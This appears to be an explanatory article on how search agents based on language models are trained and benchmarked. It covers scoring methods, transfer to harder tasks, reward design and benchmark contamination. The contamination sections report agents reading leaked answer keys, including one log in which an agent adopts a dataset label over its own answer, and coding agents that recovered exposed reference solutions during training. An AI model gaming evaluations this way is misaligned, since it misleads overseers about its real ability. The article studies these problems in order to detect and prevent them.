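The prompt's effect also suggests that format matters a great deal. Before any training, Jayadas and colleagues replaced a long system message with a short user message, and the model's EM rose 6.6-fold. Choosing the best of 12 short versions raised it about another 1.7-fold. Together, the two changes multiplied the score by about 11, more than the 3.8-fold gain from later reinforcement learning.

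In the same test program, a larger model, an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, started higher and ended at about the same level, scoring 0.199 untrained and 0.341 after Search-R1 training. The two models also differ in generation and training data, so the comparison isn't clean, but it makes the smaller model's 3.8-fold gain look less remarkable. Jayadas and colleagues also ran no supervised control. If imitating a few hundred well-formed rollouts had produced a similar score, reinforcement learning would deserve less of the credit.

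Learning to finish is still useful, and the skill should carry over easily to a new dataset when everything else stays the same. Here the agent searched the same 2018 Wikipedia with the same retriever in training and testing, and the two programs shared one prompt. None of the tests required more hops than the training questions did. The result is good evidence of transfer between question sets, but new documents, new tools and longer searches remain untested.

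### Why EM scores and judged scores don't mix

Most scores from the harder benchmarks come from an LLM judge, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.352. Jin and colleagues reported an average EM of 43.1% for their 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent on the seven datasets. When Wan and colleagues used a judge to grade the answers, a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent averaged 74.0% on datasets with the same names.

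The scorer probably explains much, but not all, of that 31-point difference. Wan and colleagues also used a Gemini model to remove ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions. They drew 125 questions from most datasets and kept all the remaining questions from the smaller ones. The cleaning left only 83 of Bamboogle's 125 questions.

EM scores can't be converted to judge scores at a fixed rate, because the gap depends on how an agent words its answers. Suppose agent A is right on 50% of questions and uses the reference wording for four fifths of those answers, while agent B is right on 60% but uses the reference wording for only three fifths. A would lead on EM by 40% to 36%, even though a perfect judge would put B ahead by 60% to 50%. An agent trained on EM has learned the datasets' wording, so it has an advantage on EM tests over an agent trained on a judge's verdicts.

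### From quiz questions to web research

Wan and colleagues tested several 7-billion-parameter agents on ten benchmarks with the same judge. They ran each question four times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the benchmarks.

| Agent | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | GAIA | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | 66.2 | 62.6 | 51.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
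| Search-R1 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 61.0 | 18.7 | 0.6 |
| DeepResearcher | 89.6 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 20.6 | 2.2 |
| WebSailor | 97.6 | 92.8 | 69.0 | 34.0 | 5.6 |
| Wan and colleagues, first version | 88.3 | 80.3 | 67.0 | 26.2 | 1.9 |
| Wan and colleagues, final version | 97.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 | 49.2 | 6.2 |

Search-R1 did almost as well on quiz datasets it had not trained on. It averaged 76.0% on its two training datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 73.2% on the five others in the suite. (Wan and colleagues label HotpotQA as out-of-distribution, which is right for their own agent but not for Search-R1, R1-Searcher or DeepResearcher.) However, Search-R1 answered fewer than one in five questions correctly on GAIA, and it was right in only 3 of 500 attempts on BrowseComp.

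Wan and colleagues' final agent did far better on GAIA, but still got only 31 of 500 BrowseComp attempts right. It had trained on the live web, so the tools were familiar and BrowseComp was new mostly in its difficulty. Some of the drop from the quiz datasets comes from the cleaning, which they applied only to the seven easier sets, but mislabelled questions can't explain a fall from 98% to 6%.

The table has no row for the untrained Qwen2.5 model, so it doesn't show how much the agents gained from training. Search-R1's 0.6% on BrowseComp could still be an improvement, because the untrained model may have scored zero.

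Results on the hardest benchmarks can also depend heavily on the tools. In *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter WebSailor with a search tool that returned only titles, summaries and URLs. It scored 1.0% on BrowseComp, compared with 5.6% when Wan and colleagues tested it with a page-reading tool as well. The GAIA scores were close, at 35.9% and 34.0% respectively. The BrowseComp difference could partly be chance, since 5.6% on a sample of 125 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. But an agent that has learned to open pages would be at a disadvantage with only summaries to read.

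### Search-R1 on a fixed collection

In BrowseComp-Plus, every system searches the same documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues also gave every system the same search tool, which returned the first 512 tokens of each of the five best matches. The tool used either BM25, a traditional method that matches words, or an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, which compares meaning. GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

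| System | Correct, BM25 | Searches per question, BM25 | Correct, embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 0.9 | 10.36% |
| Search-R1, 32B | 3.86% | 1.8 | 10.36% |
| gpt-oss-20B, low effort | 4.11% | 1.9 | 13.37% |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 21.08% | 26.9 | 34.58% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.67% | 19.5 | 42.89% |
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 23.2 | 70.12% |

This Search-R1 agent has 32 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the one in the previous table. With BM25, it answered about three more questions correctly than Qwen3-32B, a general model without Search-R1 training. With the better search tool, the two tied. This agent probably didn't start from Qwen3-32B, because the Search-R1 recipe normally uses the older Qwen2.5. The tie doesn't measure the effect of training exactly, but it gives no sign that learning to search on Natural Questions and HotpotQA helped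 much here.

Chen, Ma and colleagues also kept the same questions but added general web pages until the collection held 9.8 million documents, almost a hundred times the original number. Search-R1's accuracy fell from 10.36% to 8.33% with the embedding model and rose from 3.86% to 4.72% with BM25. These changes are small compared with the gap to GPT-5, so the artificially small collection doesn't explain Search-R1's low score. A larger test of this kind is now possible with the variant used in *CORE* (2026), which moves BrowseComp-Plus questions to an independently built collection of 553 million documents.

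### Is the model too small, or does it stop too early?

Model size helps on tasks like BrowseComp. Liu and colleagues trained agents with 8 and 30 billion parameters on an outcome reward, and they scored 4.3% and 14.9% on BrowseComp. Size wasn't the only difference, because the larger agent started from a different kind of model and was tested with a context length of 128,000 tokens instead of 64,000. Size also can't explain why gpt-oss-20B scored five times as high as the 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 on BrowseComp-Plus.

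Those two systems differ most obviously in how long they search. At low effort, gpt-oss-20B searched about twice per question and scored about the same as Search-R1. At high effort, it searched 27 times per question and its accuracy rose from 4% to 21%. The high-effort setting also makes the model reason for longer between searches, so the gain may not come only from searching more. But the share of supporting documents it retrieved rose from 5% to 32%, so at least part of the gain must have come from better retrieval.

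Chen, Ma and colleagues then skipped the search and gave Qwen3-32B all the supporting documents. Its accuracy rose from 3.49% with BM25 to 83.25%, so the model could usually work out the answer when it had the evidence, but its searches had failed to find it. Search-R1 may be worse than Qwen3-32B at working out answers from documents, but it also had little evidence to use, since its searches with BM25 returned only 2.6% of the supporting documents.

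Search-R1 seems to have learned to stop searching early. On *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark of retrieval for research agents, the 32-billion-parameter version searched only 1.1 to 1.2 times per question. Its training data may explain this, because most questions in Natural Questions need one document and most in HotpotQA need two. An agent that stops after two searches gets full reward on such questions if its answer is right, so it may never learn what to do when the first five searches fail.

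A longer context window wouldn't help an agent that searches so few times. Each search returns five results of 512 tokens, or 2,560 tokens in total, so Search-R1 read about 4,600 tokens of search results on an average BrowseComp-Plus question. An agent that searched 23 times, as GPT-5 did, would collect about 59,000 tokens. These results would overflow a 32,000-token window after 13 searches unless a program shortened or removed earlier ones.

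Wan and colleagues limited their agents to 32,000 tokens and ten turns, which may be too few for some BrowseComp questions. However, the agents could send several queries in one turn, and a separate model condensed each web page before passing it to them. Responses averaged about 8,000 tokens over the whole test set, a quarter of the limit, even after the training change that made them longest. BrowseComp questions probably needed more tokens than average, so the limit may still have prevented some correct answers.

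### Are the training questions too easy?

Wan and colleagues noticed that their first agent's training questions were much easier than those in GAIA and BrowseComp. They replaced half of the training questions with harder ones from GenQAv4. Average accuracy improved only slightly, but the agent's responses grew from about 4,000 tokens to 8,000, and it put more queries into each search call.

Next they removed faulty questions, questions that were too easy by the limits described earlier, and questions that the model got right in fewer than 2.5% of 256 attempts. This left 5,512 of the 24,000 questions. The agent trained on them opened more web pages and scored higher than the one trained on the unfiltered mixture.

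Between the first and final versions, accuracy rose from 26.2% to 49.2% on GAIA and from 1.9% to 6.2% on BrowseComp. These gains can't all be attributed to harder questions, because the final version also includes the judge reward and the other changes described earlier. Wan and colleagues report the separate effect of each change only as an average over all ten benchmarks. WebSailor's high score after training on carefully constructed synthetic questions also fits the idea that training on easy questions limits agents, but its recipe differs from the others in more than its questions.

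### Does the outcome reward hold agents back?

Liu and colleagues varied the reward but kept the starting model, training questions and context length the same. They first trained each model to imitate search rollouts. Then they applied reinforcement learning with either an outcome reward plus format penalties or their own method, SAPO, which adds credit for individual steps.

SAPO uses a graph that connects the people, places and things in a training question to its answer. When the agent first retrieves or mentions an item that is d links from the answer, that step earns a reward of 2^−d. For a question about the birthplace of the director of *Inception*, retrieving "Christopher Nolan" earns 1/2 because it is one link from the answer, "London".

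The program converts these rewards into a score s between −1 and 1 for each step, relative to the other steps in the rollout. It then adjusts the advantage A that GRPO calculated from the outcome:

step advantage = A + 0.5 × |A| × s.

In a correct rollout with A = 2, a step's advantage can range from 1 for the least useful step to 3 for the most useful. In a wrong rollout with A = −0.5, the range is −0.75 to −0.25, so training discourages a useful query less than a pointless one. The final answer still determines whether an advantage is positive or negative.

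| Training | 8B, BrowseComp | 8B, GAIA | 30B, BrowseComp | 30B, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.7% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 57.3% |
| Then outcome reward | 4.3% | 51.5% | 14.9% | 62.1% |
| Then SAPO | 4.9% | 52.4% | 42.8% | 70.9% |

For the 30-billion-parameter agent, the outcome reward added 1 point on BrowseComp and SAPO added almost 29. Both training runs used the same 1,000 questions, so easy questions can't explain the difference. At 8 billion parameters, SAPO was only 0.6 points better than the outcome reward on BrowseComp. The smaller model may be unable to benefit from better credit assignment, or its shorter context may have limited it.

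The 30-billion-parameter result is large enough that it should be replicated. SAPO's lead over the outcome reward was 28 points on BrowseComp but only 8 to 13 on the three other benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues give one score for each setting. BrowseComp has enough questions that luck in the test is unlikely to explain the result, but a single training run can turn out unusually well or badly. The outcome reward clearly helped on other tests, adding 14 points for the 30-billion-parameter agent on xbench-DeepSearch. It doesn't seem to prevent transfer to hard tasks in general, though agents trained on it may miss much of what they could learn from long rollouts.

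### Familiar and unfamiliar sources

Transfer is easier to measure when developers plan for it before training. In *Harness-1*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on gpt-oss-20B to find documents for another model to read. A surrounding program records what the agent has seen, kept and checked, so the agent doesn't have to remember it.

The agent first learned to imitate 899 rollouts on web pages, patents, company filings and BrowseComp-Plus, then trained with reinforcement learning on 3,453 questions about company filings. Its reward depended mainly on the documents it found and kept, with a bonus for using varied tools, so it was not a pure outcome reward. Jiang and colleagues separated the four training sources from four held-out benchmarks, including HotpotQA.

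Jiang and colleagues measured recall, the share of relevant documents in the agent's final selection. Harness-1 scored 7.9 points higher than Context-1, an earlier agent of the same size, on the familiar sources and 17.0 points higher on the held-out benchmarks. They take the larger held-out gain as evidence that the agent learned general search operations. However, differences calculated from their full scores show that this pattern depends on what Harness-1 is compared with.

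| Harness-1 compared with | Measure | Familiar sources | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-1 | Relevant documents kept | +8.4 | +17.0 |
| Best other open agent on each benchmark | Relevant documents kept | +8.4 | +4.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, its starting model | Relevant documents kept | +51.0 | +42.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B, its starting model | Relevant documents seen at any point | +36.1 | +7.3 |

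(The published average of 7.9 uses a gain of 6.2 points on BrowseComp-Plus, but the full scores give 8.4 for that benchmark, which raises the average to 8.4 as well.)

Context-1 was weak on two of the held-out benchmarks, where another open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, did much better. Against the best competitor on each benchmark, the gain on held-out benchmarks is about half the gain on familiar ones. The starting model is a better baseline for measuring what the agent learned, although gains over it also include help from the surrounding program. Against that baseline, most of the improvement in selecting documents carried over to the held-out benchmarks.

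The improvement in finding documents carried over much less. The starting model already came across 74% of the relevant documents on the held-out benchmarks, compared with 44% on the familiar ones, so there was less to gain. But Harness-1 also closed only 28% of the remaining gap there, compared with 64% on the familiar benchmarks. On the held-out benchmarks, Harness-1 had mainly become better at keeping relevant documents that the starting model also saw.

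### Published scores and undisclosed training

Liu and colleagues list published BrowseComp scores for several larger systems, including 52.0% for GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 49.7% for OpenAI's closed o3. They tested the openly available Tongyi DeepResearch themselves, and it scored 40.7%, slightly below their 30-billion-parameter agent trained with SAPO. All three systems date from 2025 and newer models have followed, so this is not a current ranking. Even so, open systems can score far above the 6% reached by the best agent in the 7-billion-parameter comparison.

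On BrowseComp-Plus, Jiang and colleagues found that Harness-1 selected 58.4% of the relevant documents, compared with 61.9% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 44.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both newer closed models. Harness-1 had imitated rollouts on BrowseComp-Plus questions during training, and it ran inside its own program, while the closed models used the one built for Context-1.

Liu and colleagues describe their synthetic questions, reward and training stages, and Jiang and colleagues give the number of training examples from each source, but OpenAI has not disclosed its method for Deep Research. GPT-5's 55.9% on BrowseComp-Plus therefore doesn't show that outcome rewards generalise better in larger models. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 on difficult browsing questions, rewarded individual steps, or both.

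## When does a held-out benchmark give a false reading?

A benchmark tests how well an agent searches only if the agent has to search for the answers. Many benchmarks are public datasets, so an agent with web access may find a page that lists the test question next to its answer. The underlying model may also have learned the answer during its original training. In both cases the final answer is correct, so a better judge would still mark it correct.

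### Finding the answer key

Search-time contamination occurs when an agent retrieves benchmark material, such as a question or its answer, during a test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured it in three agents from the search company Perplexity. They tested the agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions, as well as on the short factual questions of SimpleQA and the difficult science questions of GPQA. A simple program flagged a question whenever an agent retrieved a link that had the benchmark's name in its address and led to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

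For each agent, the program flagged about 3.4% of the HLE questions, 1.0 to 1.2% of SimpleQA and 1.9 to 4.2% of GPQA. Users must request access to the official copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face, but other people had uploaded open copies. In one log, the agent compares its own answer with the label in such a copy and chooses the label.

On HLE, one agent scored over 10 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest, and another over 20 points higher. The flagged questions could simply have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15%, which is good evidence that the copies had helped. The effect on the whole benchmark is much smaller. Even if the 15% means percentage points, the copies raised the HLE score by only about

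0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points.

That estimate covers a single website. Han and colleagues also limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA dropped but stayed well above those without search. Some of the excluded pages were probably copies or discussions of the questions, but others may have been new research that an agent could legitimately use. On GPQA, even turning search off made little difference, so the agents apparently didn't need the web for most of those questions.

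### From a suspicious link to a leaked answer

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage and uses a different detector for each, because a link to a dataset doesn't prove that the agent saw the answer.

| Level | What the agent retrieves | How the program detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | A search result that points to a benchmark or to a site with exam questions | It compares the address with a list of patterns |
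| Question context | A page with the wording of the question, but not the answer | It divides the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share by the length of the question |
| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page |

Human reviewers confirmed about 95% of the answer leaks the judge reported on one benchmark and all of those it reported on another. On the second benchmark, they also looked for leaks themselves, and the judge had found 83% of those. The metadata detector is much cruder. Its patterns include ordinary words such as "test" and "question", so it could flag the address of a page about blood tests.

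Wang and colleagues mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent with 30 billion parameters, on six sets of medical or scientific questions. HLE-149 consists of 149 carefully checked biology and chemistry questions from HLE. The shares of questions below are calculated from their published counts.

| Benchmark | Questions with a suspicious link | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
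|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 74.5% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical part | 29.8% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 31.9% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 31.5% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE-149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 40.6% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Suspicious links are common, but leaked answers are rare outside MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions that many exam websites reproduce. Only leaked answers consistently helped the agent. On MedQA and MedMCQA, it did worse on questions with a suspicious link than on questions without one, probably because an agent searches more when a question is hard and so is more likely to come across such a link.

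Wang and colleagues estimated how much a leak within a rollout changed the chance that an agent that hadn't yet reached the correct answer would do so at the next turn. A leaked answer multiplied this chance by 2.2 to 8.9, depending on the benchmark. The 8.9 comes from HLE-149, where the agent saw a leaked answer on only five turns. A suspicious link lowered the chance on five of the six benchmarks.

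Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores on HLE-149 by up to 4%. This seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on the 77 questions without a suspicious link. But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, so those leaks added at most 2 points to its overall score. The questions with and without a suspicious link may also differ in difficulty, and there are so few of them that the gap in scores could be chance.

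On MedMCQA, the effect may be larger than 4 points. The agent was right on 94.9% of the 507 questions with a leaked answer and on 84.7% of the others. If it would have scored the same on both groups without the leaks, they added 0.243 × 10.2 ≈ 2.5 points to its overall score. If searching would not have helped on the 507 questions without the leaks, and the agent would have got 72.5% of them right from memory, the leaks added 0.243 × 22.4 ≈ 5.4 points. Searching raised the score by 14.9 points in total, so leaked answers would account for between a sixth and just over a third of the gain. Both estimates assume that the 507 questions are about as hard as the rest.

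Leakage can be common and still have little effect on a benchmark score. Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 97% on 100 MedQA questions without search, so leaked answers could add little. With search, it opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the questions, and scored 99%.

### Answers the model already knows

BrowseComp questions are mostly too obscure for models with a few billion parameters to answer from memory, but the largest models know far more. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes three experiments on how much the largest models rely on this knowledge, then introduces a benchmark of recent facts.

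In the first experiment, a closed-book test, the models answered questions without any tools and had four attempts at each question. On BrowseComp, each model answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once. This measure is generous, because a model that got a different set of questions right on each attempt could reach 44.5% with an average accuracy of only 11.1%. The prompt also told the models to make their best guess when uncertain.

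The second experiment used BrowseComp-Plus, where the documents that support each answer are known. The researchers removed these documents from the collection but left the irrelevant and misleading ones, then let the models search as usual. Every model did worse than it had without tools. On average, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell from 26.1% to 6.2%.

*LiveBrowseComp* takes this to mean that the agents use search mainly to confirm what they already suspect, and fail when they find no confirmation. But the prompts also differed. The search prompt used for most models told them to avoid unsupported speculation, while the closed-book prompt asked for a guess. An agent that declines to answer when it finds no evidence is following the search prompt, and users would usually want that. The misleading documents may also have drawn some agents away from correct guesses.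 Repeating the experiment with the same prompt in both conditions, and counting refusals separately from wrong answers, would show how much each explanation contributes.

The result also means that we can't measure search ability by subtracting a closed-book score from a search score. When searching, these models rarely gave a remembered answer that they couldn't support, so the search score isn't the sum of recall and search ability.

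In the third experiment, the researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. In more than half of the queries, it came from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved page, and the share exceeded 60% late in the search. After the agents retrieved a supporting document, its evidence appeared in their reasoning or answer within three rounds only 25 to 32% of the time. This fits the idea that agents guess first and check later. However, information that first appeared in the reasoning didn't necessarily come from memory. If an agent combined clues from two pages to work out a name that neither mentions, the name would also count as coming from the model's own reasoning. Guessing a candidate before checking it is also often a sensible way to approach a BrowseComp question.

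### Questions about the last 90 days

If memory inflates scores on old questions, an agent should do worse on facts that are too recent for its training data. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions about such facts. The researchers collected recent events from six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They left out well-known events, because models may learn about them quickly from updates. They also left out questions whose answers could still change.

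Annotators then wrote a question about each event with at least one clue from the preceding 90 days. Reviewers searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped the question if they could replace every recent page. The answer itself can still be old. One question starts from a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026, uses its severity score to identify a similar flaw in an email marketing tool, and asks for the year of that flaw, which is 2020.

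Without tools, all 11 models scored below 2%. With tools, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the full results show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, with a mean of 28.6. The table shows the six models that were also tested with missing evidence. The first two score columns give the percentage of BrowseComp-Plus questions with at least one correct answer in four attempts, and the next two give average accuracy.

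| Model | Without tools | Search, evidence removed | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |

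If remembered answers explained the drop, the models that answered the most questions from memory should have lost the most points. The table supports this only weakly. MiniMax M2.5 answered almost twice as many questions from memory as GLM 5.1, but its score fell slightly less. Closed-book answers may be a poor measure of useful knowledge, since a model that can't give the answer from memory may still have learned facts that improve its search queries. The drop may also have other causes.

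### Were the new questions harder?

To check whether the new questions were just harder, the researchers asked people who hadn't written any of them to solve questions from both benchmarks. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, and took about the same time on both. This is the best evidence that memory explains much of the drop, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The paper doesn't report how many questions people tried. If they tried 100 from each benchmark, the comparison could easily have missed a true difference of 10 points.

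Questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for agents. Recent and obscure facts appear on few pages, which a search engine may not have indexed well. The agents all used the same search service, while a person can try another or browse a database directly. Testing the agents on equally obscure old facts from the same six databases would help separate the effect of memory from that of hard-to-find pages.

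*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark of recent facts, shows how much test settings can affect scores. A program wrote its 400 English and 400 Chinese questions about facts from after 1 January 2026. Three models that had scored 51.4% to 69.0% on BrowseComp scored only 23.0% to 42.0% on the English questions. However, the models' developers reported the BrowseComp scores and may have used different limits. *EvoBrowseComp* allowed 40 tool calls per question. With its longest reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded that limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. With a shorter setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. This 18-point difference was unrelated to whether the model knew the facts.

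The questions also seem harder. People solved 22% of them within two hours, though a different group tried LiveBrowseComp. In a manual review, 12.2% of the sampled questions failed at least one quality check, so even a perfect agent might not reach 100%.

Asking about new facts doesn't completely rule out answers from memory either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9.0% of the English questions and 14.0% of the Chinese ones without tools. It may have learned some of the facts in training, inferred them from older ones, or guessed.

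### Do the rankings really change?

*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict how models do on new questions. It reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. A correlation of 1 means that models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

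Most of the change comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which ranks last of the 11 models on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlation is 0.77 with this model and 0.92 without it. Its BrowseComp score may also come from a different test program. The score, 51.4%, is identical to the developer's figure in *EvoBrowseComp*, and its score on the Chinese version matches too. If the researchers copied these scores, the comparison for DeepSeek v3.2 mixes two sets of test conditions.

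The two new benchmarks also rank two models in opposite orders. DeepSeek v3.2 beats GLM 5.0 by 37.6% to 28.5% on LiveBrowseComp, but loses by 23.0% to 39.2% on the English questions in EvoBrowseComp. Both benchmarks limit the role of memory, so the reversal must come from something else, such as the topics, the tools or the limit on tool calls. A change in rank between an old and a new benchmark therefore isn't enough to show that one of the models had relied on memory.

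### Could training reward finding answer keys?

Contamination could also affect training. DeepResearcher and Wan and colleagues' agents trained on the live web, partly or entirely with questions from public datasets. An agent that copies the answer from a page listing the dataset earns the full outcome reward, and the update then makes the agent more likely to issue the queries that led to that page.

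An agent might then learn to paste the whole question into the search engine, or to prefer results from dataset and quiz sites. These habits would raise scores on validation questions and on any public benchmark that has leaked onto the web, but they would fail on users' questions, because their answers aren't in any dataset. Agents that search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, such as Search-R1, have little chance to learn these habits, because an encyclopaedia doesn't contain lists of benchmark questions.

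There seems to be no published test of whether search agents learn such habits, but coding agents have done something similar. In an early training run for *MACO-RL*, Zhang and colleagues found that agents had recovered exposed reference solutions, for example from leftover copies of the source code, in 12.3% of rollouts on one type of task and 42.8% of those that earned a reward. The researchers then removed the leaks they had found.

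A similar check would be easy to run on search agents. A developer could log every page the agent opens in training and search those pages for the text of the question. If rewarded rollouts contain more and more pages with the question on them as training goes on, the agent is probably learning to find them. A stronger test would be to train two agents, one with dataset sites blocked, and compare them on private questions.

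### What the remedies fix, and what they cost

No single remedy deals with both leaked and remembered answers for long.

| Remedy | Leaked answers | Remembered answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Removes those on known sites | No effect | Needs updating, and may block useful pages |
| Fixed document collection | Removes them if no document contains the question and its answer | No effect | Expensive to build, and no longer a test of the live web |
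| Private questions | Avoids them while the questions stay private | Helps only if the facts are unfamiliar | Outsiders can't check the questions |
| Fresh questions | Avoids them at first | Avoids most of them at first | Needs regular replacement |
| Closed-book baseline | No effect | Measures them, at least roughly | One more test run per model |

A blocklist is the easiest way to reduce leaks, but it misses copies on unlisted sites. In the medical tests, leaked answers turned up on flashcard, homework and exam sites as well as on dataset sites. Blocking all of GitHub, which hosts both code and datasets, would also remove many useful technical pages. Benchmark developers sometimes include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets others find and exclude copies of the dataset. Han and colleagues found that some people had removed it before uploading their own copies. They recommend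 using several filters and reporting which ones were active.

An agent limited to reputable sources can still find leaked answers. Valyu, a commercial agent that draws on curated sources, found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions. But it found leaked answers to 65 of 100 PubMedQA questions, according to the detailed results (the main text gives 78%). Valyu can search the medical database PubMed, which contains the articles that PubMedQA's questions are based on.

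With a fixed collection, researchers can check every document before the test. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus for other reasons. Commercial search services change over time and don't disclose how they rank pages, which makes results hard to reproduce and comparisons unfair. A fixed collection also lets researchers measure the search tool separately from the agent. However, a model can still answer some questions from memory, as the closed-book scores on BrowseComp-Plus show. A fixed collection also needs a lot of checking. *CORE* explains that, for the version of BrowseComp-Plus with 553 million documents, each question had to pass an automatic check, a check by a separate agent and a human review of the evidence for every step.

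Benchmark questions are hard to keep private when the agent uses the web. Its queries go to a search company, and if the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the whole question. Publishing the logs would let others check for leaks, but it would also put the questions online. Even if a question has never been published, the model may be able to answer it from facts learned in training.

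Fresh questions come closest to fixing both problems, but they take a lot of labour or computing to produce. For LiveBrowseComp, three people tried each question, and the researchers discarded it if anyone solved it within 30 minutes. Testing alone must therefore have taken at least 335 × 3 × 0.5 ≈ 500 hours of work for the 335 questions that remained. EvoBrowseComp needed less human labour but used about 40,000 GPU hours, or 50 per question. Wang and colleagues plan to replace outdated questions once a year, partly for this reason.

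Fresh questions also don't stay fresh for long, because later models may learn the facts in training. Both benchmarks' questions and answers are on Hugging Face, so an agent could find them during a test. *EvoBrowseComp* cites a 2026 report from Anthropic that BrowseComp's answers had already leaked into public data.

A closed-book baseline, which tests a model without tools, works with any of these benchmarks. Researchers can use it to set aside the questions a model can answer without search. Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions with search, including 18 of the 20 it can answer without it. It solves 42 of the other 80, or 52.5%. When comparing several models, researchers should use the questions that none of them can answer from memory, so that all the models face the same set.

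To measure what an agent gained from training, researchers also need the no-search baseline for the model it started from. With search turned off, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 2 to 7 points higher than its starting model on all six benchmarks in the medical tests. If researchers had compared the two models only with search turned on, they would have mistaken that improvement for better searching. Suppose training raises a model's score from 20% to 45% with search, and from 10% to 15% without it. The total gain is 25 points, but the benefit of searching grows from 10 points to 30, so only 20 of the 25 points come from using search better.
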